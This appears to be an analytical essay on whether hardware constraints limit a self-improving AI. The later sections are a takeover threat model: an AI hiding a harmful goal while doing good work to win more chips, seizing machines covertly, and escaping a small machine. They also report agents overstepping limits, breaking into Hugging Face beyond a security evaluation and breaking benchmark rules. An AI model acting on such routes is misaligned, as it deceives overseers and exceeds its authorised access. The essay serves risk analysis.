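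Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues that evolution tried an enormous range of designs over hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar ones, and that AI researchers then settled on much the same solution, large neural networks. He concludes that any method many orders of magnitude better must be very hard to find, and that each year of smooth progress makes its existence less likely. He adds that programmers have usually reached the limits of new hardware quickly, and that no engineer could run a modern game engine on an old Atari console.

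Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations on ordinary chips. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another of his 2023 essays, predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training as GPT-4, which he put at about 10²⁵ calculations, and that superintelligence will need far more. Training Grok 4 took 50 times as many calculations as his figure for GPT-4, and five times the top of his range, but Grok 4 didn't match people at everything. By his figures, then, software still had a good deal of room to improve before it learned as efficiently as a brain.

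Cannell's other argument against a sudden jump was that retraining takes too long. In 2023 he calculated that all the world's high-end AI chips together could do about 10²⁶ calculations a day, so an AI that seized them all would still need days or weeks to train each new generation. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents could now do about 1.5×10²⁶ a day at full speed, slightly more than his estimate for the whole world. If 10²⁴ calculations are enough to train a human-level AI, OpenAI could train a new one about every ten minutes.

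Byrnes and Cannell both see little left to gain from polishing existing methods, and both think the brain's algorithm would cost little to run. Cannell wrote in 2022 that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train about 1,000 human-like agents on about 1,000 chips in about a month, for about $1 million. That is far more than a gaming chip, but a tiny fraction of what AI companies now spend. They disagree mainly about whether researchers have already found most of the brain's method, as Cannell believes, or still lack the central idea, as Byrnes believes. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could produce a large jump on existing chips, while on Cannell's view the remaining gains would come gradually and stop not far beyond the brain.

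### Estimating the distance to the ceiling

The most detailed estimate of how far software could go on the same chips comes from the simulation by Davidson and Houlden for Forethought. It begins when AI takes over all the research at one company, replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips.

Davidson and Houlden assume that training this AI takes 10²⁸ calculations, 10,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning. Since both figures are uncertain, they use a range of 100 to a million times as many. They then guess how much better than a person the best possible learner could be.

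| Why human learning isn't the best possible | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| People live too short a time to make full use of so large a brain | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| Only a small part of what an expert learns is relevant to the job | 3 to 10-fold |
| Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300-fold |
| Brains have slow signals and can learn only through local changes | 3 to 100-fold |
| Nobody has all the best gene variants | 3 to 10-fold |
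| Evolution may have missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30-fold |
| People can share thoughts only through language | 3 to 10-fold |

Together, these gains multiply to between about 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10¹⁰. Including the gap between the AI and human learners puts the ceiling 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times above the first AI that can do all AI research. Effective training compute, which combines chips and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this distance equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

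The largest item in the table is also one of the least well supported. It comes from applying a rule for training language models, about 20 pieces of text per parameter, to a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses that takes in roughly one piece of data a second. Brains may follow a quite different rule. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that the gains would be far larger than any seen so far. The biggest measured improvement in training efficiency they found was about a hundredfold over three years.

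Cannell would presumably reject most of the table. He estimates that human learning takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations, so if human efficiency were the ceiling, software could improve on a 10²⁸ training run by only 100 to 10,000-fold. Byrnes's figure would allow about a four-million-fold gain just to reach human level, with further gains beyond that.

### The simulation and its results

The simulation has three other uncertain inputs. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8. That middle value is lower than the 10 to 28 times suggested by surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

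The second is r, with a middle value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate started at 1.4, the figure for computer vision, and rose to about 4 to count greater capability and post-training. It then fell, mainly because compute would no longer grow and software would be closer to its ceiling. The third is the exponent for the effect of adding more researchers, with a middle value of 0.3 and a range of 0.15 to 0.6. At the middle value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.2 times as fast (2^0.3).

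Each time software becomes twice as good, r falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, and progress stops accelerating. If software at the ceiling is 10¹¹ times better than at the start, this happens once software is about 70 times better. Most of the improvement would come after that, while progress was slowing down.

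Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. They also tried one version in which AI must use some of its gains to shorten training runs, and another in which AI takes over research gradually.

| Amount of progress | Main version | With retraining | Gradual takeover of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
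| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

The simulation attributes half of recent progress to software and half to chips, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software gains at the recent rate. The gradual version gives higher odds of extreme outcomes, probably because it starts with a higher r and a ceiling 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ times above the starting level.

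To see the effect of the ceiling alone, we can run the same equations with the initial speed-up fixed at 8 and the effect of extra researchers fixed at its middle value.

| Distance to the ceiling | Progress in the first year if r starts at 1.2 | Progress in the first year if r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ (about the level of human learning) | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10⁶ | 3.3 years | 5.7 years |
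| 10¹¹ | 4.3 years | 10 years |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.1 years | 15 years |

With r at 1.2, moving the ceiling a trillion times further away only doubles the progress in the first year, because software doesn't get close to it in that time. Most of the acceleration comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, and the loop less than doubles that pace. With r at 2.4, software nearly reaches the ceiling within the year in every row, so the year's progress depends almost entirely on how far away the ceiling is. Even a ceiling at the level of human learning would allow two or three years of progress in one year, provided the initial speed-up was as large as Davidson and Houlden expect.

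That speed-up is in doubt if experiments need more chips. The simulation sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1, and a lower value could reduce both the initial jump and the later progress.

The steady fall in r is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say that if large improvements need huge experiments, returns might collapse and the chips would stop progress while software was still far below the ceiling. Returns might also stay high until software was within a factor of ten of the ceiling, which would make the explosion faster than in their simulation.

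## What it means to be stuck on unsuitable hardware

Even the best possible software depends on the machine that runs it. Hardware can limit an AI in several ways, and each leaves it with different abilities.

An AI stuck on unsuitable hardware may have too few chips. A single H100 can run a fairly large model, but at 10¹⁵ calculations a second it would need about 16,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. An AI confined to that chip could keep running but couldn't train a successor from scratch by today's methods.

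The chips may have the wrong design. When running a language model, a home computer's main processor spends most of its time waiting, because it can calculate much faster than the memory can supply the numbers.

There may be too little power to run all the chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone. If its grid connection delivers only 35 megawatts, half the chips stand idle.

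A program may also run well, but only in a few large data centres. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, while a phone has less than ten gigabytes of memory. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) expect the largest models to stay in data centres for the foreseeable future. Such an AI may have all the computing power it needs, but it depends on whoever runs the data centres.

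Finally, some people argue that digital chips can't support general intelligence, or can't do so affordably. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculate that a superintelligence on today's kind of chip would need far more electricity than the United States can generate. If they are right, adding more of the same chips wouldn't help.

### How fast a large model can write

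The wrong-design problem is easiest to see in the speed at which a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition. This sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

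Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 35 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can run this model at no more than 3,350 / 35, or about 96, tokens a second. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), an ordinary desktop processor reads only about 50 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 1.4 tokens a second, provided the computer has enough memory to hold the model.

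Calculation speed is a separate limit. Each token takes two calculations per parameter, or 1.4×10¹¹ in total. The H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the desktop processor does about 10¹².

| | H100 | Home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Words per second that memory bandwidth allows | 72 | 1 |
| Words per second that arithmetic allows | about 5,400 | about 5 |

The lower limit determines how fast the H100 can produce text. Doubling its calculating speed would leave it at 72 words a second, because its arithmetic units are already idle nearly 99 per cent of the time while data arrives from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes a similar gap for a model a tenth of the size on Nvidia's older A100 chip. The chip's arithmetic units could support roughly 10,000 tokens a second, but its memory bandwidth limits it to about 145.

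A home computer can therefore run this model, but it would produce text more slowly than people normally speak. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and could produce about nine words a second, which is faster than most people read.

A model too big for the computer's memory is slower still, because the parameters have to come from the disk. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) reports a test of a model that has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. Reading them from a solid-state drive, the computer produced 0.44 tokens a second. That is about one word every three seconds, but still about 28,000 words a day. Reaching ten tokens a second would take a drive about 50 times as fast.

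These limits are only a rough guide. In tests with a single user, an H100 reached 27 per cent of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's cheaper L4 reached about 81 per cent of its own. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) attributes the H100's low figure to the time the main processor takes to launch each small step, which better software could reduce. *LazyWeights* (2026) describes an exception, a small Nvidia device called the Nano, on which arithmetic is the limit, so a faster processor would help.

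### Many slow copies

If 75 copies of a model each write a token at the same moment, the H100 can read every parameter once and use it 75 times, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Total output would rise to about 5,400 words a second, though no single copy would write faster. In practice the total is lower, because the chip must also read a separate record of each copy's text so far. On the home computer, five copies are enough to reach the arithmetic limit.

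An H100 is therefore good for running many slower AIs at once but poor for running a single fast one. This helps with research that can be split into parallel parts, but it helps little with the sequential steps that Trammell describes.

Sharing can also fail. *Cacheable by Design?* reports that when 32 streams of text ran at once from the drive, total output fell to 0.087 tokens a second because the streams kept pushing one another's data out of memory.

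Better software can reduce the amount of data the chip has to read. Cutting parameters from 16 bits to 4 raises the limit fourfold, which Patel and Singh compare to the gain in bandwidth over two generations of Nvidia chips. But with only 4 bits left to cut, this kind of saving soon runs out.

The alternative is a different chip. According to *LIMINAL* (2025), doubling or quadrupling the memory bandwidth of a large system would make a model write much faster, but beyond that the chips would spend more and more time waiting for one another. Groq's chips avoid the usual memory by keeping the whole model next to the arithmetic units. They produce about 300 tokens a second for each user from a model with 70 billion parameters, but each chip holds so little that the system needs 576 of them.

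### The hardware lottery

A mismatch between program and chip also affects which programs people invent. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By 1989, researchers had published most of the methods needed to train deep networks, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the network's errors. But ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices, for much the same reason they are bad at running language models today. Most AI researchers worked instead on programs that followed logical rules, which suited the machines and programming languages they had. Deep networks became practical only after researchers began using graphics chips built for video games.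 In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker worries that specialised AI chips now make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips, which are built mainly for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that, among language models, chips tuned for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated passes. Text diffusion may be less affected than this suggests, because a method that works on many words in each pass reads the parameters less often per word and so could use arithmetic units that now stand idle.

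An AI that improves itself could have the same problem as human researchers. It would test ideas on the chips it had and keep only the ideas that scored well per hour of computing. It might then settle on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different one would be far better.

How much unsuitable hardware matters depends on whether the chips can ever change. If they can't, the AI is right to discard a design that would always run badly on them. Its only mistake would be to miss designs that suit its chips but require several changes at once, each of which makes things worse on its own. If new chips are possible, the problem is more serious, because nobody will build the chip an idea needs until the idea has produced good results, which it can't do without that chip.

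The evidence for the hardware lottery is mostly historical, and Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The known cases are also ideas that eventually succeeded, so the record wouldn't include any better idea that still lacks suitable hardware.

### Ways out and their costs

The easiest way around unsuitable hardware is to write better code for the existing chips. Hooker counts software as part of the hardware lottery, since an idea can fail because nobody has written fast code for it. Automated researchers could write a lot of this code, so this part of the problem should shrink as AI improves.

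An AI could also simulate a chip that doesn't exist. This works for small tests, but simulating one kind of hardware on another can be extremely slow. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, needed more than eight hours of supercomputer time for one second of activity in 10 million neurons. At that rate, about 30,000 times slower than real time, an experiment that would take an hour on the new chip would take more than three years in simulation. A simple chip would take much less computation to simulate, but training a large model that way would probably still be infeasible.

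Engineers can rewire reprogrammable chips, called FPGAs, for each new idea without manufacturing new ones. However, FPGAs perform worse and are hard to program. AMD's Alveo U280, for example, has about a seventh of the H100's memory bandwidth. The programming would be less of an obstacle for an AI with plenty of research labour than it is for people, but labour can't raise the chip's bandwidth.

Designing a new chip removes the mismatch, but it takes much longer. Hooker cites estimates from 2017 to 2020 that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, that a factory costs about $7 billion, and that hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years. AI could shorten the design work, but the factory would still need time to make the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends starting early, by writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware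 before they are widely available. This also gives manufacturers a reason to build the hardware, though it may never become available.

### Hinton's mortal computers

Digital chips have to fetch parameters because they store numbers in one place and calculate in another. Fetching them also wastes energy. Patel and Singh report that reading one number from a chip's main memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as a calculation. In a brain, by contrast, each synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it.

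In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers are wasteful because manufacturers make them precise enough for exactly the same program to run on any of them. If one machine breaks, its owner can load the program onto another, so Hinton calls the program immortal.

Hinton contrasts this with analog learning machines, which use very little power because they calculate with the electrical properties of their own components. No two are quite alike, so each would have to learn to use its own quirks. What it learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the machine broke. He calls this mortal computation. An older machine could teach a younger one only by having it imitate the older one's outputs, as a pupil imitates a teacher. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

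Digital copies of a model can learn much faster together. Thousands of copies can each train on different data, then average the changes to their parameters so that every copy gains what the others learned. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also says that backpropagation, which digital machines can use, works better at large scale than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

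The same chips are thus worse than a brain in one respect but better in another, and the advantage matters a great deal for self-improvement. When one digital AI finds better parameters, every copy can use them as soon as it receives the file. On mortal hardware, each machine would have to be taught the improvement, so each round of self-improvement would take longer.

An AI that moved onto efficient analog chips to escape a shortage of power could run on much less electricity, but it couldn't copy itself to another machine. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off in learning methods that can adapt to small differences between devices but leave each trained network specific to its own device.

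*Mortal Computation* (2023) goes further and argues that general intelligence may require this kind of hardware. Hinton, by contrast, thinks large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. The energy savings are a good reason to build analog machines, but they don't show that digital ones can't be intelligent.

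### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan argue that energy use makes superintelligence on today's kind of chip highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. They scale up the power use of the Blue Brain simulation, which used about 270 kilowatts for its 10 million neurons.

| Step | Multiply by | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate 10 million neurons, slowly | | 270 kilowatts |
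| Simulate the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain | 10,000 | 2.7 gigawatts |
| Run at the speed of a real brain | 30,000 | 8.1×10¹³ watts |
| Be three times as capable as one person | 3 | 2.4×10¹⁴ watts |
| Outdo all 8 billion people together by the same margin | 8 billion | 1.9×10²⁴ watts |

The factor of three comes from the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. Even the version that has to beat only one person would need about 200 times the roughly 1.2×10¹² watts that American power stations can generate.

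Stiefel and Coggan's own totals are four times higher, apparently because of a calculation error. They say a brain is 900 million times as efficient as the simulation before correcting for speed, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by the brain's 12 watts is 225 million. The difference has little effect on the argument because the numbers are so large.

The important premise is that equal intelligence needs equal computation. Stiefel and Coggan compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. They accept that a machine needn't copy every biological detail, but estimate that leaving the detail out would reduce the power needed by at most a factor of about 1,000. Even that reduction weakens their case, because it would bring 2.4×10¹⁴ watts down to 240 gigawatts, about a fifth of American generating capacity. Powering one superintelligence would then be extremely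 expensive but possible.

A machine doesn't have to simulate a person's brain to match the person at a task. Simulating the brain in detail would take an estimated 8.1×10¹³ watts, but a pocket calculator can multiply two numbers as well as a person does on a tiny battery, because it computes the answer and ignores everything else that happens in the brain. Thinking in general may have fewer shortcuts than multiplication, but that figure is the power needed to imitate brain tissue, not the power needed to solve problems.

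Stiefel and Coggan argue that success in a limited domain, such as finding a way through a maze, doesn't count as human intelligence. But research is a much broader job, and the Claude agents that studied how to supervise a stronger AI each cost about $22 an hour. Even if all of that had gone to electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour each agent could have used at most 220 kilowatts. That is hundreds of millions of times less than 8.1×10¹³ watts. The agents didn't match people at everything, but only an extraordinarily large gap in ability could explain that difference.

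The result is very different with Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power. One H100, which uses 700 watts, would match a brain, and a machine three times as capable would need about 2 kilowatts. A million machines that each matched one brain would use 700 megawatts, about the output of one power station.

Outdoing all 8 billion people would still take about 14 times America's generating capacity by this method. But setting that target means treating humanity as one enormous mind, when most people think mainly about their own lives. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That would power nearly 80 million brain-sized minds at 700 watts each. Energy therefore limits how many such minds could run at once and how fast their number could grow, but it doesn't rule them out.

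A more recent article, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, makes the milder complaint that AI is using exponentially more energy for very small gains. If that were true, progress would be slower and more expensive. That is a reason to expect hardware to limit growth, but not to think superintelligence is impossible.

### Whether the medium matters

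Stiefel and Coggan don't rule out artificial superintelligence in principle, though others do. They expect it would need hardware closer to biology, perhaps large organic molecules.

Substrate independence is the view that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for it in the case of intelligence. He reasons that the brain is a machine whose parts follow physical laws, and that engineers will eventually be able to imitate those parts closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He counts a system that behaves like an intelligent person as intelligent, so he concludes that artificial intelligence is possible.

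Someone could reject this by denying that the brain is a machine, a view Chalmers considers unlikely, though he doesn't think the question is settled. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can simulate. Chalmers replies that engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. AI would then need that kind of device instead of digital chips.

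Substrate independence also does not imply equal speed. With enough storage and time, a home computer can run any program that a data centre can, but it might take a thousand years to do what the data centre does in a day.

The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe think that machines can never equal human intelligence. Their latest statement of the case, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), makes an argument about mathematics, which they say is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware". A computer can only run a model that someone has written or that a training process has produced, and they argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person living in an open-ended world.

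Landgrebe and Smith's main reason is that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that you can't use averages over many cases to predict what will happen in one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth rises by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times its starting level, while the typical player has about half of 1 per cent left. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that training on past data can't prepare a machine for a world that keeps changing in ways the data don't contain.

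The difficulty is real, but it shows only that good results in training don't guarantee good results later. An AI can do well without a guarantee, as people do. A self-driving car, for example, needs to be as safe as a human driver, but its safety doesn't have to be mathematically certain. The computer scientist William Rapaport gives this reply to an earlier version of the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that today's mathematics can't produce a perfect model of a brain. They haven't shown that future mathematics can't, or that an intelligent machine needs such a model.

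Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are useful partial models, and that flaws in AI benchmarks don't prove their own thesis. They predict that AI won't be able to cope with material unlike anything in its training. Experiments can test this claim, and it is getting harder to defend as AI takes over more of the work at the companies that build it. Even if the prediction held for some human abilities, an AI could be dangerous with the rest.

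### Consciousness and capability

Some objections to machine intelligence are really about consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the machine. Chalmers argues that a computer could be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that behave identically. The person would act as before and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that consciousness would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade without the person noticing, so he concludes that it would probably remain.

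Others hold that consciousness needs living tissue, and nobody has a test that could settle the matter. The answer would affect whether people owe AI systems moral concern, but not what the systems can do. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone, pointing out that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, argue that machines can only partly imitate the human mind and will never have consciousness or a will. A machine without a will could still cause harm, because it can pursue a goal that a person gave it, or one that it reaches through behaviour its training rewarded. For example, an agent in *PostTrainBench* broke the rules by using OpenAI's models, whether or not it wanted anything.

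## Whether an AI on poor hardware could still be dangerous

An AI that can never get more or better hardware is dangerous only if software can make it capable enough to cause great harm on the hardware it has. In a large data centre, better software may be able to make an AI far more capable than any that exists today.

Even if poor hardware can support a dangerously capable AI, the software still has to get that good, and the AI needs a harmful goal and some way to affect the world before it can do harm.

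If the AI can gain hardware, its first machine matters much less. Getting a better machine may take much less ability than doing great harm. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Such an AI might be able to escape a small machine well before it could threaten humanity.

### Breaking a signature scheme for $100,000

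The clearest case of dangerous skill at modest cost comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is authentic). NIST, the American standards agency, was considering HAWK as protection against future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack, which was better than those already known, in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. For a small version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering the secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

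The person working with Mythos knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on how to organise the project. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible. Another made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

The fees came to about $1,700 an hour. If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour, that would pay for about 550 of them, or roughly one for every 3,000 that OpenAI has.

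In a second project, Mythos attacked a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. The weakened version had 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and Mythos sped up the best known attack on it by a factor of 200 to 800. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the result was correct.

Neither attack threatens a system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger keys are still impractical to break. The AES attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which will never happen. A similar flaw in a widely used scheme could let criminals impersonate banks and software companies until engineers replaced the scheme. Such a flaw would be very expensive, but it wouldn't come close to ending civilisation.

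HAWK is therefore good evidence that an AI running on a few hundred chips can do expert work with harmful uses. It isn't evidence about home computers, because Mythos ran in a data centre.

### Mythos as a hacker

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests of hacking ability into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

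The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Emberson (*Disclosed CVEs*, 2026) counted about 1,300 in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered organisations up to $100 million of free AI use to check their software, so much of the rise may have come from more searching rather than a more capable AI. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

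According to Epoch AI, the security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the security flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. But many small models can search different parts of a program at once, so this work suits cheap machines.

It is also unclear how much damage such skills would do against serious defences. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation that every other model failed, Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts. But Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, notes that the institute's tests couldn't show whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

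Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in reported incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. A poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies, and three months is a short time. Even so, a model's ability to break into computers is clearly far from enough to cause a wave of successful attacks.

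The gap between a wave of attacks and an existential catastrophe is even wider. Even after a very destructive attack on the world's computers, most people would be alive and know how to rebuild. To threaten everyone, an AI would need a way to go from attacking computers to killing or controlling people on a huge scale.

Harms that spread by themselves need the least hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Once a virus designed as a weapon was spreading, it would not matter how many chips its designer ran on. But someone would have to make the virus first, which takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The results on HAWK and hacking are not evidence that an AI could manage that step.

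### Twenty million researchers or two hundred

Poor hardware reduces how many copies of an AI can run and how fast each one thinks. Chan and colleagues estimate the number for a leading developer with good hardware. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5×10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The chips can therefore do the work of

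10¹³ / (5×10⁵) = 2×10⁷

researchers, or 20 million. Allowing a tenfold error either way in the tokens per working day gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which introduced the method, arrived at 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It counted only tasks that AI could already do, whereas Chan and colleagues' figure is for AI at the level of expert researchers.

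Suppose the AI has only a thousandth of those chips. By OpenAI's figures, that is at most 1,700 H100s, which would use about 1.2 megawatts. Also suppose the AI runs so poorly on these chips that each copy works at a hundredth of a person's speed instead of matching it, and that no extra copies fit.

| Hardware | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer's inference compute | 2 million researchers | 20 million | 200 million |
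| A thousandth of it | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| A thousandth of it, with each copy 100 times slower than a person | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

On the middle estimate, losing 99.9 per cent of the chips would still leave more researchers than any AI company employs. They could still make a discovery like the AES attack. Mythos wrote about a billion tokens to find that attack, or 2,000 working days by the same conversion. The developer's full inference compute could generate that many tokens in nine seconds. A thousandth of it would take under two and a half hours, and the slow version would take ten days. The real times would be longer because the work doesn't divide perfectly among the copies, but these figures show that a shortage of chips alone is weak protection against a single dangerous discovery.

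Slowness is better protection. Thousands of very slow copies that together do as much work as 200 researchers are less useful than the researchers, because each copy needs 800 hours, or about a month without a break, to finish a task that takes a person eight hours. A project that would take a person a year would take the AI almost 23 years if its steps had to be done one after another.

An AI this slow couldn't do harm that depends on reacting quickly to people. A reply that takes a person ten seconds would take it about 17 minutes, so it couldn't hold a phone conversation, steer a robot through a busy street or outmanoeuvre security staff who were locking it out. It could still work on problems that stay the same while it thinks. Some of the bugs Mythos found had survived for years in heavily tested software, and ciphers can stay in use for decades. It could also write letters, or give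 a patient group of people a plan to carry out at normal speed.

Even then, defenders with faster AI would probably find most of the same flaws first. A slow AI would be most dangerous if nobody else had a faster one, or if the defence took a long time however fast the defenders could think, as with vaccines, which have to be tested and manufactured.

The table also treats every copy as an expert of ordinary human quality. No group of 200 human experts has ever come close to destroying humanity, though very few have tried. If better software could make an AI on the same chips much more capable than humans, the number of copies would matter much less. A few slow minds that were far better than any person at strategy or biology might find a way to do great harm that 20 million ordinary experts would miss. Nobody has evidence about such minds, so this is the weakest point in any argument that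 a small stock of chips is safe.

### Getting more machines

An AI that can act outside its own computer has several ways to gain hardware. The most obvious is to rent it. If an AI earns 10 per cent more each month than its chips cost, and spends everything on renting more, it could rent a thousand times as many after about six years. If it earned 50 per cent more, it would need 17 months. But margins like these would be hard to keep, since anyone can hire a similar model and offer the same services for less. The AI would need a skill that others lacked, or a dishonest source of income.

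An AI might not need to break any rules to get more hardware, because companies give chips to systems that make money. If it had a harmful goal that its developers hadn't noticed, its easiest way off poor hardware would be to do good work until a company gave it more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

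An AI could also take over machines without permission. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents went beyond a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But after breaking into a computer, an AI also needs enough memory there to run a copy of itself, and it has to use the machine heavily for a long time without the owner noticing.

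Ordinary computers are poorly suited to running an AI, but there are a great many of them. A home computer running a model with 70 billion parameters can write up to about 1.4 tokens a second, or 120,000 a day. By Chan and colleagues' conversion, that is about a quarter of a researcher's daily output. A million such computers would therefore match about 240,000 researchers, though each computer would take about four days to do a researcher's daily work. This assumes that a model of that size could match an expert, and that the computers had 35 gigabytes of memory to spare, which few do.

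Data centres would be far better hosts. Epoch AI notes that most AI chips are outside the leading labs, but that the labs may hold a much larger share within a few years. That shift would leave an escaped AI with fewer places to rent or steal computing time. It would also put more of the world's chips within reach of an AI already working inside a lab.

Finally, an AI could design hardware that suits it better. Chan and colleagues mention that AI already helps with chip design. An AI without a factory would have to persuade a company to make the chip, but that might be easy if the chip also ran other models well. This is the slowest way to escape poor hardware, because the AI would have to wait for the factory to make the chip.

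### From a cluster to a single chip

An AI may also stop being limited by poor hardware as its software becomes more efficient. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

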